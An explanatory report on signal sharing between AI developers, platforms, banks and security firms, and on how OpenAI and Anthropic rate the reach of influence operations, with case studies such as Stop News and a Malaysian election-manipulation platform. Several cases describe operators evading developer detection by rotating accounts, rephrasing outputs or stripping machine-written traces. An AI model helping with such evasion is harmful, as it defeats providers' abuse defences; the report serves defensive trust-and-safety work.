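# Signal sharing between AI developers and social media, payment and security firms

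## What AI developers, platforms, payment firms and security firms each see

Signal sharing is when companies give one another information that helps them find abuse of their services. Signals include account names, web addresses and prompts, which are the text users type into a model. Social media platforms and security firms shared signals before chatbots were common. AI developers have joined them since fraudsters and propagandists began using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and Anthropic's model Claude to write their material.

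Firms share signals because none of them sees a whole campaign. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places AI developers in an "intermediate" phase, after people have acquired internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they release finished posts or malware. Email and internet providers are upstream of that phase, and social media platforms are downstream. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and relies on public research, press reports and other companies' data for the rest.

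### A scam from prompt to complaint

In a hypothetical scam, a crew sells memberships in a gold-trading club that does not exist. One of its targets is a retired engineer in Leeds.

A member of the crew opens an account with an AI developer and asks, in Chinese, for ten short English advertisements aimed at readers over sixty. The developer then has the account's email address or phone number, the internet address it connected from, any payment card details, the time, and the prompt. Some of this may be false, because crews disguise their location with virtual private networks or buy access from resellers who open accounts in bulk. If a crew runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, the developer receives no prompts.

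The model returns ten advertisements. The developer has their exact wording, so an investigator can later search for them online, but the developer has no record of which one, if any, the crew used.

The crew buys space for the fourth advertisement on a social network, which records the advertiser's account and card, the audience the crew asked for, the link, and how many people saw the advertisement and clicked. The engineer clicks, and the link opens a private chat with "Claire", who claims to have made money from gold. The messaging firm knows both phone numbers, when the two accounts were in contact and whether anyone reported Claire. If the app encrypts messages end to end, the firm cannot read them unless a participant shares them. The AI developer can sometimes read the engineer's replies, because the crew pastes them into the chatbot for translation. The developer may therefore hold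 much of his correspondence without knowing who he is, although he has never dealt with the company.

After three weeks the victim transfers £8,000. His bank records the amount, the time, the receiving account and any warning it showed him. The receiving bank knows who opened that account and where the money went next. If he had paid in cryptocurrency, an exchange would have the wallet addresses. The AI developer sees at most a later prompt in which the scammer boasts about the money.

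Claire stops answering, and he complains to his bank and the police. His complaint records a victim, a loss and Claire's phone number together. He probably does not mention an AI model, since he has no way of knowing that one wrote her messages.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Date Bait", a scam very likely run from Cambodia. The crew bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men using keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a receptionist, which sent the men to the messaging app Telegram, where "mentors" pressed them for larger and larger payments by bank transfer or digital wallet. OpenAI's investigators call the steps of such a scam the ping (cold contact), the zing (stirring emotion) and the sting (taking the money). They had the crew's status reports, which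 included the sum it hoped to take from each man and suggested that it had hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure. Staff may inflate the results they report to a boss, and only payment records could show whether these were accurate.

### An influence operation leaves fewer records

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Suppose a government secretly pays a marketing firm to make voters in a neighbouring country distrust a candidate. The developer of the AI model the firm uses may see the firm's plan, the biographies of invented citizens and the comments requested in batches of fifty. The social media platform sees which accounts log in from the same place, who follows them and how many people view their posts. A hosting company knows who rented the server for the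 firm's fake news site. If a newspaper or radio station picks up the story, only that outlet has figures for its audience.

Investigators usually can't trace the campaign beyond this point, because no victim makes a bank transfer and misled readers don't know they have anything to report. Investigators instead measure reach, meaning how many real people saw, shared or acted on the content after it left the AI model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic grade reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far an operation's content spread beyond its own accounts.

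The word "real" matters in that definition because operators can reply to their own posts, and those replies shouldn't count as reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes some networks that used OpenAI's models to write such replies and make their posts look popular. Outsiders can often spot a fake account from its age, stolen photograph or lack of followers, but the platform has the log-in records that tie such accounts together.

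A developer also cannot estimate reach from the text it holds. In another case from February 2026, OpenAI found that some posts from a single batch drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The popularity of the posting accounts probably explained more of the difference than the wording did.

AI developers have to work even to find the posts written with their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an Iranian operator who apparently rephrased articles after ChatGPT had written them. A search for the exact words would have missed these articles, so the investigators had to compare the meaning of the two versions. The same report describes a likely Chinese operation that placed Spanish-language articles in newspapers in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador, at least one of them marked as sponsored. OpenAI could identify the articles and the newspapers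 but could not establish how many people had read them.

### What a developer can supply and what it needs back

Signals differ in who holds them and in how easily another firm can act on them.

| Kind of signal | Example | Can an AI developer supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | An email address, phone number or user name | Yes, for its own accounts |
| Payment details | The card behind a subscription; the bank account that took a victim's money | The card, yes; the bank account only if an operator mentions it |
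| Prompts and outputs | A request for fifty comments against a candidate, with the model's answer | Yes, and often nobody else can |
| Keywords | The name of a fake investment club | Yes, if it appears in chats |
| Infrastructure | A domain, a server address, a link to malware | Yes, if operators name it in chats or in code they upload |
| Hashes | A short code computed from an image, by which another firm can recognise the image without receiving it | Yes, for images it holds |
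| Distribution data | Views, real followers, clicks on an advertisement | No; platforms hold it |
| Harm data | Victims, losses, networks that intruders entered | No; banks, payment firms, police and security firms hold it |

Security teams use the term "indicator" for a technical signal of a known operation, such as a domain or server address. Indicators are easy to share because machines can act on them. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks sources of spam and malware, asks for little more on its submission form than the type of item (an IP address, domain, web link or email), the type of threat, and the reason for suspicion. Prompts are much harder to share because they may contain a victim's private messages, and a person usually has to read them in context to understand them.

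In one case, Anthropic divided its signals according to who could use them. A China-based studio had built more than twenty dating apps in which Claude played most of the "people" users could meet. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 users. Anthropic published the domains, a server address and the names of two app packages. It privately gave Apple and Google the identities under which the studio sold its apps and the tricks that got them through app-store review. It gave other AI companies, whose models had handled photographs and suggested replies, the details that concerned them. The apps charged users for messages and matches. Anthropic could count the conversations itself, but it gave no figure for what users had spent.

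The firm that receives a signal should send an outcome report to the sender, or to the scheme through which the signal came, saying whether the signal led to action. The report can be as simple as a yes or no. A full report would show the developer how many accounts the platform removed, how many real people had followed them, and what victims lost.

In August 2024, Microsoft exposed a set of websites that it attributed to STORM-2035, an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI used that report to find related ChatGPT accounts, saw that the same people were writing posts for X and Instagram, and told other companies. Meta, which owns Instagram, then publicly linked the Instagram account to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at people in Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two operations before. As OpenAI recounts it, Meta's answer covered who was behind the account, not how many people had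 seen it.

### Three ways of sharing

In the simplest form of signal sharing, an investigator at one firm sends a counterpart at another a list of accounts and an explanation. The sender can include sensitive detail, select information the recipient can act on, and ask what happened. Some firms have made the arrangement permanent. Through the Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange, which Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* dates to 2024, Meta trades scam signals with partners in finance, retail and telecommunications. But firms have to build each link separately. Lucien Taylor, who supports the Global Signal Exchange, a scheme for sharing scam signals, told New Business that notices between pairs of firms are "not equal to the scale of the problem".

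His solution is a clearing house, a shared database that many firms add signals to and draw from. The Aspen Institute lists several besides the Global Signal Exchange, each built around what its members can block. Domain Trust serves the companies that register and host websites, and the Beacon Network flags cryptocurrency wallets. The APWG's *eCrime eXchange (eCX)*, an older kind of security-industry database, handles six types of cybercrime data. A clearing house saves firms from making hundreds of separate arrangements, but signals have to fit a common format, and the circumstances that made a signal suspicious tend to be left out.

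Published findings reach everyone, including small firms, journalists and victims who don't belong to a sharing scheme. They also reach the operators, who learn how they were detected. A developer that publishes must leave out most personal details, and readers have no obligation to respond.

However firms share signals, it matters whether the recipient is a rival or a company in another sector. Operators often use several models, as the dating-app studio did, so one developer's ban achieves little if they carry on with a competitor's product. Sharing between rivals helps with this problem, though it raises antitrust questions. It gives each developer more prompts and account data, the kinds of data it already has, but information about views, victims and losses has to come from other sectors.

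### How the developers' threat reports began

A threat report is a developer's published account of misuse that it found and stopped on its own models. OpenAI issued its first, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), on 14 February 2024. The report announced, together with Microsoft, the closure of accounts tied to five hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and gave information sharing and public transparency as its reasons. OpenAI's report on influence operations followed that May and credited years of similar reporting by social media platforms and independent researchers. Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, described OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish such reports. Anthropic published its first, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), on 23 April 2025, although its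 title is dated March. It covers four cases, and in three of them Anthropic had not confirmed that the users ever used what they made. Anthropic published again in August and November 2025 and in September 2026, and by mid-2026 OpenAI had begun to issue shorter reports on single cases.

### Why counts of banned accounts do not measure harm

Threat reports nearly always include the number of accounts or networks that the developer shut down. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), for example, reports more than 40 networks since February 2024. These counts measure the developer's own work. They rise when detection improves, even if the amount of abuse stays the same, and a campaign that nobody noticed counts as much as one that took people's savings.

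The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the size of the damage. In one weapons case in its 2026 report, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team building software for an armed drone swarm, but eight had done only ordinary freelance work. In Mali, a single subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned that user, but the finished system ran on local computers with a local model, so the ban did not affect it.

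OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that large scam centres very often respond to takedowns by starting again with different methods. After WhatsApp closed one crew's fake investment groups, the crew told its targets that a competitor had reported the groups falsely. Counting bans would make this look like a success for WhatsApp, even though the crew was still talking to its targets.

Developers occasionally see a ban's effects outside their own models. In June 2024 OpenAI banned an operation it called A2Z, which wrote mainly about Azerbaijan and its neighbours but also commented on European politics. The social media accounts that OpenAI had identified then stopped posting throughout the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. This is better evidence of a ban's effect than the number of accounts banned, though the operators may have had other reasons to stop, or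 other accounts. OpenAI could see that the posting had stopped because the accounts were public, but it cannot see private chats or bank transfers in the same way.

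## Stop News: how an estimate of reach was revised

In October 2024 OpenAI published an estimate of how far a Russian influence operation, which it named Stop News, had spread. A year later it lowered the estimate because French investigators and independent researchers had shown that some of the evidence behind it was probably fake. OpenAI gave both estimates as categories on the Breakout Scale, so understanding the revision requires knowing the criteria for each category.

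### How the Breakout Scale works

Ben Nimmo devised the scale while he was head of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyses social media. He later co-wrote OpenAI threat reports that use it. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) points out that investigators who come across a live operation rarely know what its operators want and can't poll the audience before and after, but they can see whether a message has moved from one group of people to another. Nimmo calls the place where operators first plant a message the insertion point. A breakout happens when the message spreads from there into a new community, onto another platform or into the press.

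| Category | Test | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, and the message stays in the community where operators planted it | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died within a couple of hours |
| 2 | Either one platform with a breakout, or several platforms with none | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
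| 3 | Several platforms, with breakouts on several of them, but no mainstream media coverage | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the press reported them |
| 4 | Mainstream media report the message or embed the operation's posts | An Iranian fake story about Qatar's World Cup preparations, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or similar figure repeats the message | A false claim about 5G and COVID-19 that the actor Woody Harrelson shared on Instagram |
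| 6 | The operation triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The Russian hack of the US Democratic National Committee in 2016, after which its chair resigned |

A rating describes an operation at one moment and can later go down as well as up. For Category 4, an outlet has to carry the content in its main product, such as a newspaper article or a broadcast, and not just mention it in its Twitter feed. Hostile coverage counts too, because it can still bring the message to people who had not seen it.

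None of the six tests sets a minimum audience. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still put the operation in Category 6, because an investigator who found it beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent.

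He was wary of big totals for the same reason that he avoided audience thresholds. News outlets had reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen the agency's posts. That figure left out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, did not remove fake accounts, and did not show how often each person saw the posts. The scale avoids these problems, but it ranks only potential impact. A politician who repeats an operation's message moves the operation up the scale even if everyone who hears the message rejects it.

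### The partnerships that earned Category 3

Meta found the operation first. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Torrey and colleagues, 2024), its quarterly report for the middle of 2024, described a Russian network of fake news sites aimed at French speakers in Africa and at English speakers. One site posed as a British outlet, listed the address of *OK!* magazine as its own and used the tax number of an unconnected marketing firm. Meta removed 20 Facebook accounts, 14 Facebook Pages and nine Instagram accounts. About 300 accounts had followed the Pages and about 1,800 had followed the Instagram accounts. The operators had spent around $2,800 on advertisements, paid for mostly in US dollars.

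Meta judged that it had removed the network before the network built a real audience. It did not publish how many people saw the advertisements or what share of the followers were real. Platforms can sometimes tell whether followers are real. Franklin and colleagues noted that the 32,000 followers of another Russian network included fake accounts in Brazil, which suggested that the operators had tried to buy popularity.

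OpenAI started its investigation with the indicators in Meta's report. It found ChatGPT accounts that wrote articles for the fake news sites and short comments for X. The same accounts wrote Russian advertising copy for businesses around St Petersburg, so OpenAI suspected that a marketing company was involved. Some of the comments may also have been posted on Facebook and Instagram, but OpenAI could not check because Meta had already removed the accounts there.

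Stop News did badly on social media, where most of the X accounts that OpenAI identified had follower counts in double digits. Its websites seemed to have done better. A school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and an association of chambers of commerce in California had apparently announced "information partnerships" with the operation's British news brands. The announcements, which appeared on the partners' own websites, typically offered the organisation publicity and gave the news site a way to reach its members.

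If these announcements were genuine, people with no connection to the operation had agreed to work with it. OpenAI rated Stop News Category 3, mainly because of these apparent partnerships. The rating was generous even if the announcements were genuine, since Nimmo's test requires breakouts on several platforms. OpenAI said it did not know how the partnerships came about or whether the news sites had stayed in touch with the partners. An email to the church might have raised doubts early, but OpenAI's report does not mention one.

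### Who wrote the announcements

VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, was studying the same operation under the name "AI-Freak". It published its findings jointly with the British Foreign Office and the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, on 12 June 2025 (EEAS, *African initiative*, 2025). The joint report tied the network to African Initiative, a Russian news agency. According to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, the EU has imposed sanctions on African Initiative and its editor-in-chief.

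VIGINUM thought African Initiative had probably subcontracted the work to a web marketing company, which fits what OpenAI had suspected. According to Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*, the websites carried several thousand articles, mostly on subjects such as cinema, sport and music, apparently to get other media to link to them.

VIGINUM and other researchers also showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws in the supposed partners' websites to add the announcements without the administrators' knowledge. Search engines tend to favour pages that established sites link to, so the operators may have placed the announcements more to improve search rankings than to reach readers in Yorkshire.

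In October 2025 OpenAI accepted this finding and moved Stop News to Category 2, which OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes as activity on several platforms "without significant breakout to authentic communities". The correction took a year. The evidence was on the websites of a school, a church and a business association, so neither the prompts OpenAI held nor the account data Meta held could have settled the matter.

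VIGINUM also found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had dropped sharply after Meta and OpenAI published their reports, which is some evidence that the exposure had an effect. OpenAI saw the same change in the prompts. However, the operators continued and put more effort into video. Meta had warned in 2024 that hired crews with their own websites would carry on for as long as customers gave them work, whether or not the work was effective.

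### What the 2025 figures leave out

By 2025 the operators were using ChatGPT to turn long Russian texts into scripts for short news videos and to translate the scripts into French. An AI-generated newsreader, made with another company's tool, presented many of the videos on YouTube and TikTok.

OpenAI reported the kind of figures that any visitor to these channels can see. The main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The YouTube and TikTok channels had about 1,900 followers each. On TikTok, 56 videos had 5,855 likes, or about 105 each; one video had 63,300 views and another had 87. The YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views across 50 videos. The most popular had 37,000 views and the least popular had 126, as Nimmo and colleagues reported.

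The fake newsreader's videos drew a quarter of a million views, about a seventh of them from one video. The total would be the same whether fifty people each watched one video or one person watched all fifty. It could also include automated traffic, people outside the countries the operators cared about, and people who left after a few seconds. A like shows only that an account pressed a button. YouTube and TikTok could remove some of this uncertainty with their records of where viewers were, how long they watched and how they found the video. Finding out whether anyone changed their mind about France or Russia would also require surveys before, during and after the campaign.

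OpenAI lowered the rating even though it could count a larger audience than before. In 2024 its evidence from social media was a set of tiny X accounts and Meta's total of about 2,100 followers. In 2025 it counted a quarter of a million YouTube views but saw no sign that anyone had shared the videos elsewhere or that the press had cited them. On the Breakout Scale, views on an operation's own channels are not enough for Category 3.

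### One prompt and six audiences

Fish Food is OpenAI's name for the operation behind a batch of posts, reported in February 2026, whose view counts varied widely. OpenAI linked the operation's ChatGPT accounts to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user had asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

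These figures fit OpenAI's explanation that the popularity of the accounts mattered most, but OpenAI gave follower counts only for the two extremes. Followers also don't explain the whole gap in views, which was more than 2,500 to one. The large account's tweet drew roughly one view for every four followers, while the small account's drew about one for every fifteen. Timing, X's recommendation system or bought views could explain the remaining difference.

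OpenAI also could not establish how the tweets got from the ChatGPT user to the X accounts, none of which declared a link to Rybar. The 150,000 views show that the operation reached people outside its own network if a sympathiser with a large following picked up the text, but not if Rybar controlled or paid the account. OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category 3 because its content had spread widely across social media without reaching mainstream news outlets.

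The deception with the greatest social media reach in OpenAI's October 2024 report was a post that ChatGPT had not written. An X account, probably run from the United States, posted a fake error message to make the account look like a Russian troll whose ChatGPT credits had run out. One screenshot shows the original post with five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, so those figures gave almost no idea of how many people heard the story.

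### Category 4 with a small following

OpenAI placed two other operations from its February 2026 report in Category 4, although both did poorly on social media. The first, Trolling Stone, defended an alleged Russian cult leader who was under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, but regional Argentine news sites published some of its articles. OpenAI learned of the second, No Bell, through a lead from Meta. The Russian operator placed commentary on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name and no credible evidence that he existed.

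Code for Africa, an outside group that researches disinformation on the continent, then traced part of the distribution. It confirmed 42 of the 53 articles and found that websites had published them 77 times in total, Vanguard reported. The articles appeared on at least 27 sites in eight countries, and 45 of those publications were on platforms associated with Independent Media, South Africa's third-largest media group.

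These findings both support and complicate the Category 4 rating. Earlier investigations had flagged 13 of the 27 sites, and all 13 had helped to pass off state-sponsored narratives as independent journalism. An article on such a site is weaker evidence of a breakout than an article that fooled an ordinary editor. In the Argentine case, OpenAI could not confirm how the articles had been submitted and accepted, so some of the uncertainty that led to the revision of the Stop News rating remains. Nobody published readership figures for either operation.

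| Operation and year of rating | Evidence of reach | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt Comment, attacks on Alexei Navalny's foundation (2024) | Most X accounts had no followers | 1 |
| Storm-2035 (2024) | Most posts had few or no likes, shares or comments | Low 2 |
| A2Z (2024) | The largest X following was 222; some real people replied | High 2 |
| Stop News (2025) | About 255,000 YouTube views; no sign of re-sharing | 2 |
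| Fish Food (2026) | One tweet had over 150,000 views; no mainstream coverage | High 3 |
| Trolling Stone (2026) | Pages typically had a few hundred followers; regional news sites ran articles | Low 4 |
| No Bell (2026) | One Page had about 3,000 followers; African news sites ran articles | Low 4 |

The categories in the last column are based on what kind of boundary a message crossed, not how many people it reached. An obscure news site can be enough to move an operation from Category 3 to Category 4. Trolling Stone is in a higher category than Fish Food, but no published evidence supports the conclusion that it reached more people.

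### Signals that flow towards the developer

The Stop News and No Bell investigations both began with information from Meta. The Storm-2035 investigation began with a report Microsoft had published, which any developer could have used. That investigation led Meta to link two Iranian campaigns.

The operators used the ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI traced from it to write articles, typically of 700 to 900 words, for five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative. They also wrote comments for more than a dozen invented people on X and one on Instagram. OpenAI could connect the websites to the social media accounts because it saw the text for both. One user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure proved Iranian cyber operations more effective than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI did not find that article online. It rated the operation at the low end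 of Category 2.

Such leads were common. Of the eight influence, spam and similar cases in OpenAI's October 2024 report, four started with published work by outsiders: Meta, Microsoft, researchers at Clemson University and people who had written about the fake error message. Both cases that OpenAI placed in Category 3 were among these four. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that platforms and journalists are more likely to notice content that spreads, while a developer that searches its own logs will also find campaigns that hardly anyone has seen.

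The Clemson lead concerned posts praising the ruling party before Rwanda's 2024 election. People had used ChatGPT to write at least thousands of tweets. None that OpenAI identified got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, but the tweets' hashtags sometimes ranked among the top ten trends on X in Rwanda. The party's official account, with over 300,000 followers, had repeatedly used one of the same hashtags, so OpenAI could not tell how much the generated posts had contributed to those rankings. X would have been better able to work this out.

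People outside the developer may also notice what happens after a ban. In 2025 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts behind a suspected Chinese operation, "Nine—emdash Line", that attacked the Philippine president among others. The news site Philstar.com independently found part of the network on X, where it had continued after the ban. Some of the A2Z accounts, which had gone quiet after OpenAI's ban in June 2024, also resumed posting in late August, and a few of the new posts appeared to come from another company's model.

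### Harassment that needs no audience

Low reach does not always mean low harm. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". The user had earlier asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister, but ChatGPT refused. The operators apparently went ahead without it. Investigators found matching posts online and could compare them with the user's account. The YouTube videos had at most four views each, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108.

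The same user described efforts to silence Chinese dissidents. In one case, operators claimed to have provoked a critic called Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies so that X would restrict his account. OpenAI saw that X had restricted the account but could not confirm why. X would know whether false reports had triggered the restriction. The operators wanted to reduce Hui Bo's audience, and they could succeed without having an audience of their own.

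*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a broader version of this criticism. It accepts the Breakout Scale for operations that try to go viral but finds it poorly suited to those that can succeed without wide exposure. Anthropic, which also uses the scale, had called in April 2025 for additional ways to assess operations that build relationships and work their way into communities. The paper proposes a framework that takes account of individual conversations between people and AI, integration into communities, and information contained in the models. Public view counts would help little with the first two. An investigator would need to see private conversations, or know how real members of a group treat the fake ones.

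## Nine influence operations found on Claude

OpenAI had to revise its rating of Stop News because the decisive evidence was on other organisations' websites. In September 2026 Anthropic published nine cases of influence operations at once, and in each it also depended on outside evidence once the operators' material had left Claude.

Anthropic picked the cases as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. The table gives its own account of each.

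| Who ran it | How Anthropic found it | Rating | Evidence for the rating | Who received indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic, linked to the influence arm of the Wagner mercenary group | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | 4 | Daily FM radio broadcasts; Telegram channels and local news outlets carried the content | No recipient named |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Continuing investigations in the region | 2 | Content stayed on the network's own sites and X accounts | Industry partners, through a published sample and a fuller list available separately |
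| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, targeting Malaysia | Internal detections | 2 | Several platforms, no sign of spread to real communities | Published; no recipient named |
| Users producing content for Russian state media, on four accounts | Internal detections | None | A Telegram post with about 2,000 views; at least one item went on air | Industry and research partners |
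| Three users tied to Iranian state propaganda bodies | Internal investigations | 3 | Sympathetic channels on the Iranian messaging app Eitaa and other platforms carried the content | Industry and research partners |
| One user in Bangladesh, promoting the Awami League party | Internal investigations | 3 | Matching videos on several channels across three platforms | The platforms that carried the videos, and other partners |
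| Users linked to the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group | Internal investigations | 2 | Distribution through the group's own media and supporting accounts | Published; no recipient named |
| One user in Kenya who also worked for retail brands | Tip from OpenAI | 1 | Posts stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | No recipient named |
| One user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Internal investigations | 3 | Activity on several platforms | Other industry partners |

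Anthropic did not publish an outcome report for any of the nine operations, so readers cannot tell whether a platform removed anything because of Anthropic's indicators.

### Seventy news sites, few visible readers

LKM Company registered about 70 news websites within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each site posed as a local newsroom, with invented journalists and a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts promoted the articles in comments. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and adapted others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different countries.

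The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement from real people. The sites took different political sides in different places, which suggested that LKM was working for paying customers. A group of 318 articles generally supported the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo, including in its dispute with Rwanda. Anthropic found no evidence that a government was directing the work. It could not confirm who had commissioned the articles, but LKM's bank would be better placed to identify the customers.

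Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, before it could build a real audience, but the dates suggest that early disruption doesn't fully explain the small audience. The sites were already publishing on 11 September 2025, when they posted almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least eleven weeks to find readers. If it still had almost none, the content itself probably failed to attract them.

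Counts of likes and reposts may leave out some readers, however. LKM designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, and people who arrive from a search can read an article without leaving a public trace. Search engines and the company that hosted the sites could count those visits.

### A dashboard full of artificial views

The Malaysian case has far larger audience figures, but they are less reliable. According to Anthropic, the Istanbul company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform and sold access to it. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and it targeted them on race, religion and royalty. It also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. Software made each account behave like an ordinary user's for a while before the operators used it.

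A dashboard recorded the likes and views that these accounts generated for each target, with figures in the millions for one senior government official. Anthropic could not verify these figures because they came from the operator's own tools, and a company that sells fake views has a reason to exaggerate how many it delivers. Anthropic also saw a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

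Even accurate figures would not have measured reach, since fake accounts produced the views. The views could still have increased reach indirectly if they led X to recommend the official's posts to real users. X could check this by comparing how widely it showed the posts before and after the artificial views began.

The operation also included a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dated from 10 May 2026, and a YouTube channel with one video. Anthropic's report covers disruptions up to August, so the site was less than four months old when the company intervened. Early disruption explains a small audience more plausibly here than in the LKM case, although the X accounts may have been older than the site.

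CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not said who paid for the Malaysian activity, exactly when it took place or whether it concerned a particular election. Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, denied involvement and sought clarification, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA*.

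Two months later, the MCMC was still seeking information from Anthropic. The communications ministry said the regulator would decide what to do once it had more, according to CNA's *Malaysia wants Anthropic to explain AI use in influence campaign* (2026). The following week, a deputy minister told parliament that the investigation had made no progress because Anthropic had not responded, Malaysiakini reported in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*.

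Anthropic could give the regulator prompts, code and account details, but it could not establish whether the million views had arrived. The MCMC would have to ask X about that. Anthropic also found that the operator had sought a contract with the MCMC, apparently without success. A developer might hesitate to send user data to an agency that the user had tried to win as a customer, though Malaysiakini gave no reason for the delay.

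An earlier Malaysian dispute shows why investigators need to ask platforms precise questions. In 2025 Malaysiakini found at least 263 Facebook accounts that were artificially boosting support for the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. The Vibes' *No evidence of fake social media accounts promoting PM, says Deputy Minister* (2025) reported that the deputy minister called claims of such a network unsubstantiated, and that Meta said it had detected no abnormal activity on the prime minister's page. Focus Malaysia reported the removal of 76 accounts after Malaysiakini's investigation. Meta's statement and the report of removals can both be true, because activity on a politician's page can look normal while fake accounts praise the politician elsewhere.

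### The radio station in Bangui

Anthropic learned of the highest-rated operation through outsiders. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner Group, had shown that in 2017 the group created and funded Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking user there used Claude to write daily stories for the station with pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and told the model to remove anything that made the text look machine-written.

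A tip from the researchers started Anthropic's internal review, and their reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. According to Anthropic's records, the user had Claude draft employment contracts for the station's staff that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, along with a three-strike dismissal process. The user then scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. The user also forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents.

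Anthropic put the operation in Category 4 but published no listener figures. Radio has no public view counter, so measuring the audience would probably take a survey in the Central African Republic.

It is debatable whether the broadcasts themselves count as a breakout, because they aired on a station the operators already controlled. However, one of Nimmo's examples of Category 4 is a false story about a disabled American warship that the Russian state television channel Zvezda took from a pro-Kremlin writer's online article. Coverage by local news outlets is better evidence of a breakout in the Bangui case, provided those outlets were independent of the operation.

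The audience is also hard to interpret in the case that Anthropic left unrated. Its users wrote for established Russian outlets, including Sputnik Moldova, RIA Novosti and the broadcaster RT's English-language newsroom. The items Anthropic could match to published content ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that RT had broadcast. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude. RT's viewing figures would be a poor measure of the model's contribution, since the channel already had an audience and would have filled the airtime with something else.

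### Bangladeshi videos on channels Anthropic could not find

One user in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, produced fake news supporting the Awami League, which has been out of power since the 2024 uprising. The user wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The user used a custom program to request batches from Claude, each with 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. The user rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection.

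Other steps turned the text into audio and video. The user intended these for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural party supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels across all three platforms but could not identify every channel that had carried the output. It found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts it had seen. That finding is weak because Anthropic could not count viewers on channels it had not found, and text searches are of little use for finding stories read aloud by a synthetic voice.

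The user had written a script to upload videos in bulk, so YouTube could use its records to link channels that received uploads from the same source. It could then supply the viewing records that Anthropic lacked. YouTube would also need to act because the script scheduled videos a month or more ahead, and they could keep appearing after Anthropic had banned every account used to write them.

### Do the ratings fit the scale?

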